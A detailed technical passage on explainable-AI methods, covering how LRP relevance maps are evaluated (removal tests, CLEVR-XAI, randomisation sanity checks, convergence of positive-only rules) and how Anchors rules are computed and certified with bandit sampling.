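Researchers test a relevance map directly by choosing something measurable that a correct map should predict, such as which pixels are essential to the network's prediction, and checking whether the map predicts it. Several of LRP's developers also designed tests on which LRP does well, and the most damaging result came from researchers outside that group.

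### Deleting what LRP ranks highest

Samek and colleagues ran their removal test, which overwrites small squares of a picture in order of relevance, on two ready-made convolutional networks. One was trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, and the other to recognise scenes using MIT Places. They used 5,040 pictures from each collection and gave the scene network another 5,040 from a third, SUN397.

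The test compared LRP with a random pixel order and two older methods that also work backward through the network. Sensitivity analysis ranks each pixel by the magnitude of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Deconvolution sends a signal back through the network's filters and drops negative values along the way.

Deleting squares in LRP's order lowered the score most on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, though Samek and colleagues had tuned neither. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order. They attributed this to pictures unlike the network's training data, for which the network's derivatives are not very informative.

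The comparison used weak baselines. It left out gradient times input, which nearly equals the epsilon rule with a small ε on a ReLU network. LRP may therefore have beaten sensitivity analysis largely because it multiplies by the pixel values and keeps the sign, as gradient times input also does. If pixels are ranked without regard to sign, some of those deleted will be ones that were lowering the score.

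Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good map is sparse and orderly and so compresses well. On ImageNet, LRP's maps averaged 154 kilobytes as PNG files, compared with 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity analysis. However, a small file doesn't show that a map reflects the network, since a blank heatmap would compress best.

In another experiment, the removal test was run on one network at successive stages of its training. The heatmaps' scores rose along with the network's accuracy, so removal scores from two different networks can't show which one has the better explanation.

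Overwriting pixels produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on. Remove and Retrain addresses this by deleting the top-ranked pixels from every training picture, training a new network on the altered pictures and measuring how much accuracy drops. In this test, pixel rankings from the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings.

But retraining tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a network recognises horses by a caption in the corner of the photograph, and a correct heatmap marks the caption. A new network trained without captions can learn to recognise the horses themselves and be just as accurate, so the test would count the correct heatmap as a failure. For someone checking a model already in use, the original removal test is more relevant, even though the altered pictures look strange.

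### Questions with known answers

CLEVR is a set of pictures of coloured cubes, balls and cylinders, with questions about them. A program generates both the pictures and the questions, so researchers can tell which object each answer depends on. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used this information to test relevance maps without altering the network or its pictures.

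The dataset contains 10,000 generated pictures, each showing three to ten objects. It has 39,761 simple questions about a single object, such as what a small cyan ball is made of, and 100,000 harder questions that can involve several objects. The background is a plain grey surface that contains no clues to the answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the target object. If the target has n pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie on it. The average target covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so an evenly spread heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. The table gives the averages of both measures for correctly answered simple questions.

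| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only rule with the bounded-input rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The version in the top row was the best of the LRP variants tested. A composite that used the epsilon rule in the last three layers performed equally well or slightly worse. Using the epsilon rule in all the fully connected layers gave consistently worse results, and using it throughout the network gave very bad ones. Folding batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers did not improve the results.

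The figures are somewhat too favourable to every method, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same simple questions they used for the reported results. They also tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels and kept the best for each method. For LRP's mass accuracy, the best was to square the relevances before adding them up, which favours maps with a few high peaks. If a one-pixel target has a relevance of 4 and four background pixels have 1 each, the target holds 50% of the relevance but 80% of the squared relevance. Both measures require maps without negative values, so they can't test the signs of the relevances.

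A more basic worry is that the network might use parts of the image outside the object, such as its shadow, to work out its shape. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only colour questions, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, almost the same as before, and rose to 0.90 on questions that the network answered with near-total confidence.

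Relevance maps can also help explain some of the network's wrong answers. When the question was about the colour of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown". LRP placed the relevance on a small brown cylinder nearby and none on the ball, which would explain the mistake. In another picture, the network answered "brown" for a red ball, and 88% of the relevance was on that ball, so the network had apparently located the right object but misclassified its colour.

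### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no known answers. The tester replaces the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, computes the heatmap again and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until every layer is random. Randomising the upper layers makes the network's output meaningless, so a map that explains the output should change. They reported that guided backpropagation failed this check.

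Sixt, Granz and Landgraf applied the check to LRP in *When Explanations Lie*, using 200 ImageNet pictures. Heatmaps from the positive-only rule stayed nearly identical after they randomised some convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so they compared each new map with both the original and its negative.

They also kept the original weights and explained a randomly chosen class instead. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the positive-only maps for the right class and the random class scored very close to 1. Methods without this fault scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one picture, they rescaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1, and the absolute differences between the two maps added up to less than 0.001.

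### Why the later layers drop out

The positive-only rule causes this when it is applied over many layers. Once a picture has passed through the network, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in fixed fractions. The fractions for one layer form a matrix, with a column for each sending neuron and a row for each receiving one. No entry is negative, and if biases absorb no relevance, each column adds up to one. Passing relevance down the network means multiplying it by one such matrix after another.

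Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer, and each neuron sends three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one quarter to the other neuron in that lower layer. The table shows how relevance moves down the network in two opposite cases, one where the upper layers have put all of it on the first neuron and one where they have put all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the first neuron | All relevance starts on the second neuron |
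|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

Each layer mixes the two neurons' relevance a little more, and nothing ever undoes the mixing. After ten layers, the two starting points give practically the same result. In matrix terms, the product of all the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

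C ≈ c γᵀ, so that C v ≈ c · (γᵀv)

Here v is the relevance passed down from the upper layers. Because γᵀv is a single number, v can only change the strength of the heatmap's pattern c or reverse its sign. The pattern still depends on the picture and the lower layers, but hardly on the layers that distinguish a cat from a spaniel.

Negative entries can prevent this. If each neuron instead sends 5 times its relevance to one neuron and −4 times to the other, as the basic rule can do, the difference between the two starting points grows ninefold at every layer. The large cancelling messages that make the basic rule's heatmaps noisy also keep those heatmaps dependent on the class.

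Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved the convergence for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, under mild further conditions. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so they also measured the convergence in practice. They passed two random relevance patterns down from an upper layer and computed the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two patterns are the same.

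| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | No convergence |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | Among the fastest to converge; median similarity above 0.999999 even on a six-layer network |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Similarity of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Composite, basic rule in the fully connected layers | Convergence begins in the convolutional layers of VGG-16; affects the whole map on ResNet-50 |

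The proof does not cover the α = 2, β = 1 rule because its matrices contain negative numbers, so the evidence for that rule is only experimental. The study did not include the gamma rule, but that rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, so a large γ in many layers probably causes the same problem.

Composites only partly avoid this problem. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but they can't change the details within a region. Such a map can therefore show roughly where the evidence is, but its fine detail is unreliable. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of just 7 by 7 positions. A few overlapping filters cover that whole grid, so the mixing spreads over the entire picture.

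Contrastive heatmaps, which subtract one class's map from another's, don't solve the problem either. If the two maps have the same pattern, their difference has that pattern too, or is nearly zero if the user first rescales them to the same total. Good localisation scores on ImageNet didn't reveal the fault because most ImageNet pictures show one main object, and a map that marks prominent features for any class will tend to highlight that object.

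### The dispute over randomisation

A group that included several of LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which disputes that randomising a network from the output layer downwards is a good way to evaluate explanations. One problem is that a worthless method, such as a program that ignores the network and draws fresh noise each time, gets a perfect result because its map changes after every randomisation.

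The other difficulty is that a correct map shouldn't change completely. Randomising the upper layers doesn't change the values below them. Suppose two neurons just below the randomised layer have values of 10 and 0.1, and each gets a new weight drawn from the same normal distribution. The first neuron's contribution will be larger in magnitude more than 99% of the time. An accurate map of the new network would therefore still highlight the first neuron, so some similarity to the old map isn't a fault.

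This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it is a weaker defense of the positive-only rule. That rule also gave almost the same map when explaining a different class, which leaves the weights and neuron values unchanged.

Arras and colleagues reply that the positive-only rule, which does very badly in the convergence tests, performed best in their own CLEVR-XAI tests. They suggest that convergence may matter mainly in networks with very many layers, whereas theirs had twelve. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found almost complete convergence in a six-layer network, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

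A better explanation is that the class and the question enter their networks at different points. In an image classifier, the choice of class to explain enters only at the output, and LRP has to carry it through every layer to the input. In the CLEVR network, the question enters halfway up, next to the output of the convolutional layers, and changes the values of the neurons above that point. The matrices therefore differ from one question to the next, so the heatmap can follow the question even if the starting relevance has almost no influence. Arras and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that an image classifier processes a picture in much the same way for all classes.

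The results are therefore compatible. Positive-only rules can show which parts of the picture were active in answering a question, but they don't reliably show why a classifier preferred one class to another. With ordinary image classifiers, the reason for that preference is usually what matters, so CLEVR-XAI is poor support for using the rules on them.

### Shifted inputs and manipulated maps

Kindermans and colleagues proposed testing an explanation method by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it. Every neuron's value and every prediction stay the same, so in their view the explanation should too.

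A linear model is enough to show the problem. Let f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The basic rule gives relevances of 3 and 0. Now add 1 to both inputs and subtract 5 from the model:

f = 3 · 2 + 2 · 1 − 5 = 3

The output is still 3, but the relevances are now 6 and 2, and the bias receives −5. The second feature has gone from irrelevant to helpful because of a change in how the data are stored.

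One possible defence is that the basic rule treats zero as the absence of a feature, so moving the zero point changes the question. This works if zero has a meaning, such as no ink on the paper. In photographs, the zero point usually depends on how the images were preprocessed. Arras and colleagues expect that gradient times input would have done considerably better if they had subtracted the average from their images, because the grey background would then have had values near zero.

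Whether LRP passes this test depends on the rule used in the first layer. The bounded-input rule uses only a pixel's distance from its lowest or highest possible value, which doesn't change if the limits shift with the input. In the example above, it gives 3 and 0 both before the shift, with limits of 0 and 1, and after it, with limits of 1 and 2. The flat rule also passes because it ignores pixel values. The higher layers need no special treatment because the shift doesn't change their values.

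Deliberate manipulation of a heatmap is harder to prevent. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can make the heatmap show a chosen pattern by altering the picture so slightly that it looks the same and gets nearly the same scores. The attack worked on LRP, among other methods. Sarpong and Commey treat such attacks as a well-documented weakness of attribution methods generally.

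The attack requires someone who wants to mislead, so it matters little to an engineer debugging a network with their own photographs. It matters much more if a company submits heatmaps to a regulator as proof that its model ignores a forbidden feature.

According to *Playing the Network Backward*, a later paper by Dombrowski and colleagues recommends replacing ReLU with softplus as a defence. But LRP's epsilon rule failed on softplus networks in Ancona and colleagues' experiments. Also, if the user smooths the network only while computing the heatmap, the heatmap explains a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

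### How the rules compare in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward*, a recent paper largely from the institute that helped develop LRP, compares explanation methods on several tests. It uses 565 test pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, and the networks include a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The researchers chose every method's settings on a separate set of 50 pictures, which is fairer than the tuning in CLEVR-XAI. In the table, localisation is the share of relevance on the object, the removal score is the area under the curve over the first 20% of deletions, and sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small changes to the picture.

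| Method, on ViT-B/16 | Localisation (higher is better) | Removal score (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| The new method, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

A different method scores best in each column. The new method, an alpha-beta rule with extra settings that concentrate the relevance, puts the most relevance on the object but has the worst removal score of the four LRP-type methods. Established LRP rules also led the removal tests on the two convolutional networks, with the epsilon rule ahead on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues' result from a decade earlier has held up against stronger competitors, although no single LRP rule scores best in every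 test.

The rule with α = 2 and β = 1 produces the steadiest maps in the table. When the same study randomised all the weights of the vision transformer, the rule's new maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. Its steadiness may therefore come partly from a weak dependence on the network, since a map that responds little to anything will also respond little to noise. This needs to be checked before a rule is chosen for its stability.

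On VGG-16, maps from the epsilon rule kept a correlation of 0.341 with the original maps after full randomisation of the weights, even though the closely related basic rule doesn't converge. Some of this similarity probably comes from the picture, because its pixel values enter the map whatever the weights are.

*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished heatmaps. By this measure, the trained and randomised networks differ sharply once a single layer is randomised, even where their heatmaps look alike. This helps to locate the fault, because the calculation does change, but the change is lost when relevance is summed at the pixels. The heatmaps, which are all that most users see, still fail the test, as the researchers accept.

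### The horse and the source tag

LRP's best-known practical success was revealing a shortcut in an image classifier, which Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. The classifier recognised horses in photographs with good accuracy, but on many of these photographs the LRP heatmap hardly marked the horse. Instead, it marked a source tag, a line of text in the corner that named where the picture came from. Many horse pictures in both the training and test sets carried the tag, so test accuracy couldn't reveal the shortcut.

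They then edited the pictures to test the suspicion without relying on LRP. The classifier no longer recognised the horse once the tag was removed, so it had needed the tag in those pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse, which shows that the tag could produce the label without a horse in the picture.

Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image patches, so the finding is weak evidence about heatmaps of deep networks. It is also a single success, and nobody has published a count of how often a suspicious heatmap leads to an edit that changes nothing.

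### Checks to run on one's own model

A benchmark result for VGG-16 may not carry over to another network, but most of the tests above take only an afternoon to repeat. A user should choose the propagation rules before running the following checks, starting with the quickest.

1. Add up the relevances and compare the total with the logit. A large gap means that biases or the stabiliser have absorbed much of the score. A match shows only that the software works.
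2. Take pictures that contain two of the classes, compute a map for each class and rescale both maps to the same total. If they look alike, the map can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. Using the basic rule in more of the upper layers may help.
3. Randomise the last layer, then the layers below it, with several random draws. Count a map as unchanged if it has only switched sign. An unchanged map is a warning, but a bigger change doesn't make a better map.
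4. Run a removal test on pictures that played no part in choosing the rules, with more than one way of replacing the deleted pixels. Include a random order and gradient times input. If LRP doesn't beat gradient times input, its extra rules are adding nothing. On a few pictures, a search for the most damaging order shows how much room for improvement is left, a comparison that Arras and colleagues also suggest.
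5. Paste one object into different places on different backgrounds. Keep the pictures in which the prediction depends on the object, and see whether the relevance moves with it.
6. Add faint noise to a picture and compare the maps whenever the score barely changes. Read the result together with the second and third checks, because a map that ignores the network will look very stable.
7. Turn the heatmap into a forecast about an edited picture, such as "without the tag, the score for horse will fall below the score for dog". Write the forecast down before running the network, and test it on many pictures, by removing the feature from some and adding it to others.

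## Computing an Anchors rule step by step

An anchor is already a prediction about how the model will behave on altered inputs, whereas a user has to derive such a prediction from a relevance map. To compute an anchor, the method searches through possible rules and tests each one by running the model on altered inputs.

### What the search is looking for

A rule is a set of conditions that are all true of the input. For a text, a condition is usually the presence of a word. For a table it is a value or a range, such as "age between 28 and 37", and for a photograph it is the presence of one patch. The conditions can differ from the model's inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used conditions about neighbouring words to explain a program that labels words as nouns or verbs. One rule was that "play" is a verb when a particle comes before it, as in "to play".

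The quality of a rule depends on two numbers. Let f be the model, x the input, D the perturbation distribution and z an altered input:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), for z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy rule A

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A), for z drawn from D

Precision measures how reliably the prediction repeats when the rule holds, and coverage measures how often the rule holds. A good anchor has high precision first and then as much coverage as possible. Nobody can compute the precision exactly for a large model, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that it reach a threshold τ with high probability:

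maximise cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability comes from the random sampling. A rule's precision is fixed, but a lucky sample can make it look higher than it is, and δ limits how often that leads to wrongly accepting a rule. Here, τ is 0.95 and δ is 0.05.

Take a model with three features that are each 0 or 1. It predicts 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1. The input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, so the prediction is 1. The perturbation distribution redraws every feature outside the rule as 0 or 1 with equal chance. Only eight rules are true of this input:

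| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.625 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| b = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| c = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a = 1 and c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b = 1 and c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

Under the rule a = 1, for example, the prediction changes only if b and c are both 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Two rules pass the threshold, and the anchor is "a = 1 and b = 1" because it has twice the coverage of the other.

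The rule c = 1 would be even better, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, but it doesn't apply to this input, where c = 0. The table also shows that adding c = 0 to a = 1 lowers the precision from 0.75 to 0.5. The value of c therefore worked against the prediction, but a reader who sees only the anchor won't learn that.

The number of possible rules grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with thirty. Checking them all is impractical, so Anchors builds rules up gradually.

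### Adding one condition at a time

The search starts from the empty rule, which every input satisfies. If that rule passes the precision threshold, the prediction hardly depends on anything the perturbation changes, and the anchor is empty. Otherwise the search makes one candidate rule for each possible condition, estimates each candidate's precision and keeps the most precise one. It then extends that rule one condition at a time in the same way until the rule passes the threshold.

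In the example, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625, which is below the threshold. Of the three single conditions, "a = 1" and "b = 1" tie for the highest precision, so suppose the search keeps "a = 1". The next candidates are "a = 1 and b = 1", with a precision of 1, and "a = 1 and c = 0", with a precision of 0.5. The first meets the threshold, so the search ends.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this greedy version. It can't undo an early choice, and it looks for a short rule without directly considering coverage. A slightly larger model shows the first weakness. It predicts 1 if a and b are equal, or if c, d and e are all 1. The input has a 1 in all five places, and the perturbation again redraws features as 0 or 1 with equal chance. The rule a = 1 has a precision of only 0.5625, since b still has to match a, while the rule c = 1 has a precision of 0.625. With exact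 precisions, a greedy search would start with c, d or e, then add the other two, and return a rule with a coverage of 0.125. It would never consider the rule "a = 1 and b = 1", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the B best candidates in each round instead of one. With B = 3, the search above would keep c, d and e and still miss the better rule. With B = 4, it would also keep a or b, and the next round would add the other to it. Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10 for all their published examples.

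The beam search also continues after it has found a valid rule, because a longer rule can have more coverage than a shorter one. For example, a rule with two independent conditions that each hold for 10% of the perturbed inputs has a coverage of 1%, while a rule with three independent conditions that each hold for 60% has a coverage of about 22%. The search keeps the valid rule with the highest coverage so far and discards any candidate that doesn't beat it, since adding conditions to a candidate can't raise its coverage. In the three-feature example, the only candidate left after "a = 1 and b = 1" has a coverage of 0.125, so the search drops it without running the model.

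A rule that fixes every feature at its exact value has a precision of 1, so in principle the search always finds a rule. However, a rule that fits only the original input explains very little.

### How many samples certify a rule

Suppose the method draws n perturbed inputs that satisfy a rule, and all of them receive the original prediction. If the rule's precision were below 0.95, the chance of this would be below 0.95ⁿ. That chance is at most 0.05 when

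n · ln(1/0.95) ≥ ln(1/0.05)

which gives n ≥ 58.4. So 59 agreeing samples are enough to certify a precision of 0.95, provided that someone tests a single rule once and sees no disagreement.

The real algorithm needs more, partly because most rules produce some disagreements. It measures the distance between the observed precision p and a possible true precision q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

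KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The lower confidence bound on the precision is the smallest q for which n · KL(p, q) ≤ β, and the upper bound is the largest such q. A larger β makes the bounds wider. With p = 1 and β = ln(1/δ), the formula gives the same 59 samples as before. The table shows how quickly the required number of samples grows once the model's prediction changes on some samples, with δ = 0.05.

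| Observed precision | Samples until the lower bound reaches 0.95 | Samples until it reaches 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 | 29 |
| 0.99 | about 122 | about 42 |
| 0.97 | about 614 | about 82 |
| 0.95 | never | about 180 |

Ribeiro and colleagues accept a rule only when the lower bound on its precision is above τ, and reject it only when the upper bound is below τ. If the true precision is very close to 0.95, sampling can go on almost indefinitely.

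Software such as Alibi, Seldon's open-source library, avoids that by relaxing the test. Alibi accepts a rule when the observed precision is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. With the usual threshold of 0.95, a user can be confident only that the precision exceeds 0.90. A user who wants confidence that it exceeds 0.95 can shrink the margin or raise the threshold, but should expect a longer wait.

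Alibi also makes β larger when the beam is wider, because testing more rules gives chance more opportunities:

β = ln((1 + (B − 1) · number of features) / δ)

For the three-feature example with B = 10, β rises from 3.0 to 6.3, and certifying a precision of 0.95 takes 124 agreeing samples instead of 59. However, the formula does not account for repeated checks. The code checks the bounds after each new batch of samples and accepts the rule the first time it passes, so the real rate of wrong acceptances may be higher than δ.

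### Choosing between candidates with KL-LUCB

Before the search certifies a rule, it has to choose which candidates to keep, and this also requires running the model. Sampling every candidate equally would waste most of the samples on obviously bad rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means drawing one perturbed input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise, so the rule's precision is its average reward.

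They use KL-LUCB, an algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. When the search keeps one rule, each step works as follows:

1. Find the leader, the candidate with the highest observed precision.
2. Among the others, find the rival whose upper bound is highest.
3. Draw more samples for these two only, and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound.

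The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1. For a beam of B rules, the algorithm compares the weakest rule in the current top B with the strongest candidate outside it.

These bounds have to hold for every candidate at every step, so they are much wider than those in the last table. Alibi computes L = ln(405.5 · K · t^1.1 / δ), where K is the number of candidates and t is the step, and sets β = L + ln L. With three candidates, β is already 12.4 at the first step, about four times the 3.0 needed to test one rule once.

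Clear differences still take few samples to settle. In the second round of the example, the candidates have precisions of 1 and 0.5, and about 100 samples of each are enough. Ties take many more. In the first round, a = 1 and b = 1 both have a precision of 0.75, and a greedy search would need roughly 2,400 samples of each before the gap between their bounds fell to 0.1. That is nearly 5,000 model runs for a choice that makes no difference. Doubling ε to 0.2 would cut the number to about a quarter. Ribeiro and colleagues mention the problem and suggest a larger ε or δ, or a cap on the number of samples. A wide beam also helps, since with B = 10 all three candidates fit and they need no comparison.

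The Alibi software uses the same default δ and ε as the paper, but its default beam width is 1, according to Seldon's reference page *anchor base*, so it runs a greedy search unless the user changes the width. Alibi's user guide also names two parameters differently. It uses "tau" for the bandit's tolerance, which the paper calls ε, and "threshold" for the paper's τ.

### Changing the perturbation distribution changes the anchor

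Precision and coverage both depend on the perturbation distribution, so a different distribution can produce a different anchor for the same model and input. We could change the three-feature example so that each feature outside the rule flips with probability 0.05 and otherwise keeps its original value.

| Rule | Precision, equal chance | Precision, values mostly kept | Coverage, equal chance | Coverage, values mostly kept |
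|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.625 | 0.907 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 0.75 | 0.9525 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| b = 1 | 0.75 | 0.9525 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| c = 0 | 0.25 | 0.9025 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9025 |

With a fixed at 1, the prediction changes only if b flips and c doesn't, which has a probability of 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.0475. So a = 1 qualifies by itself, with a precision of 0.9525, and has higher coverage than the old anchor. The rule b = 1 has the same precision and coverage, so the search may return either. A reader given "a = 1" could conclude that b doesn't matter, but the model predicts 0 for a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.

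The new anchor holds for inputs that differ from the original in very few places, but a reader who applies it more widely will be wrong more often. An anchor therefore needs to be reported with the perturbation distribution used to compute it, just as an LRP heatmap needs to be reported with its propagation rules.

Coverage depends even more on the input distribution. The rule "a = 1 and b = 1" describes the same set of inputs in both cases, but its coverage goes from 0.25 to 0.90. Comparing the coverage of two anchors makes sense only if both values are computed under the same distribution.

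### Tables: ranges and borrowed rows

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues replace all the features outside the rule with values from a single other row of a validation dataset. This preserves the correlations among those features, because the values come from one real person or loan, but they can still be inconsistent with the features the rule fixes. If the rule fixes "relationship = husband" and the other row belongs to a woman, the resulting record would not appear in any census. Goerke and Lang, in a book chapter on Anchors, describe another common default, which replaces each feature outside the rule with a set probability and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The last example shows how much that probability can matter.

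Numerical columns must first be divided into ranges, because a rule such as "income = 41,327" would cover almost no rows. The ranges are usually quantiles, which each contain the same number of rows. On loans from the website Lending Club, Ribeiro and colleagues' method returned the rule "credit score of at most 649" for a loan that the model predicted would go bad. For a loan predicted to be repaid, the rule combined a credit score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

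Ranges also limit how precise a rule can be. Suppose a model's prediction switches at the age of 40 and one of the ranges runs from 35 to 45. A rule that fixes this range still lets the age fall on either side of 40, so even a rule with a condition on every column may fall short of 0.95. Alibi then returns the best rule it has found and warns that the rule falls short of the threshold. Seldon suggests using more ranges, which raises the attainable precision but lowers coverage. Goerke and Lang warn that carelessly chosen ranges can obscure the decision boundary that the user wants to see.

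Unbalanced data cause another problem. If a model labels 97% of the rows "healthy", a randomly drawn row will usually receive that label whichever features the rule fixes. The empty rule therefore has a precision of about 0.97 and qualifies as an anchor, which is correct but doesn't help a doctor asking about one patient. Goerke and Lang encounter this problem in cervical cancer data and build the perturbations from a subset in which most cases are cancer, which lets the search find features that matter. Coverage then describes the subset, so a high value no longer means that the rule applies to many real patients.

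### Text: placeholders, similar words and language models

For text, the Anchors paper describes replacing words outside the rule with similar words. The official code doesn't offer this, though it can use the language model BERT. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) found that by default the code inserts a placeholder for an unknown word, and proves that this procedure replaces each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. If a word occurs twice, each occurrence is replaced or kept independently, whereas LIME removes both at once.

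The code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the most coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) defends this choice by arguing that shorter anchors tend to have larger coverage. When coin tosses decide which words are kept, the two goals are the same, because all the words in a k-word rule are kept with probability 1/2ᵏ, whichever words they are. The goals can differ if coverage means the share of real documents that contain the rule's words, since "film" is far more common in reviews than "vapid".

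Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* shows how much the replacement matters. The model is a logistic regression that counts words, with an accuracy of 76% on test reviews. It labels this sentence negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Seldon explained this one prediction five times:

| Replacement for words outside the rule | Anchor | Estimated precision |
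|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | flashy | 0.99 |
| One of the 100 most similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| One of the 20 most similar words, favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, all gaps filled at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, one gap filled after another | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

The placeholder makes the task easy. A model that counts known words can leave it out, so each altered sentence is the original with some words deleted. Deleting words never adds praise, and half of the other words stay in place each time, so "flashy" seems to be enough. The language model can instead replace "emotionally vapid" with "deeply imaginative", which turns the label positive, and the rule needs more words to prevent this.

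These are single runs, so part of the variation may be chance. The last run also used batches of only 10 samples and estimated coverage from 100. Even so, it would be a mistake to report "flashy" as the reason for the label without mentioning the placeholder.

Unrealistic samples can make an anchor too long, because strange text may change the model's prediction for reasons that never arise in practice. They can also make it too short, because the altered text may contain nothing that could change the prediction. Replacing words with similar ones doesn't fully solve this. Seldon's samples include "narratively blue and economically vapid", which is grammatical but not something a critic would write. Ribeiro and colleagues' own method turned a question about the animal in a picture into one asking what toenail "is paired in this flowchart". The model still answered "dog", and the anchor for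 that answer was the single word "What". Some of the other altered questions were more sensible, so the anchor does reveal a weakness in the model, but its precision was calculated from the sensible and nonsensical questions together.

A language model fills the gaps in a masked sentence with words that fit the rest of it, so its samples are closer to text that people write. Filling all the gaps in one pass is faster, but the model predicts each word independently of the others, which leads to phrases like "socially an exercise". Filling them one after another avoids this but takes a separate pass for each word. Alibi can save time by reusing masked sentences. For example, it can produce 100 samples by masking only 10 versions of the sentence and filling each several times, but the samples vary less.

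A language model makes the text more realistic, but it fills the gaps with words that fit the remaining ones. If the remaining words are scathing, the replacements will tend to be scathing too. The label then stays the same partly because of the replacements, but the method attributes this to the rule. Using a language model is reasonable for studying how the classifier behaves on real reviews containing these words, but less suitable for finding out which words the classifier itself responds to.

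### Images: superpixels and generated backgrounds

An image has too many pixels for a rule about each one, so Anchors first divides it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. A rule specifies which patches must stay unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches showing a beagle's face and pasted other photographs over the rest. The classifier still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when the face appeared under water, in the sky or on a human body. The researchers take this as a sign that legs and a plausible setting affect the network's prediction less than a person would expect.

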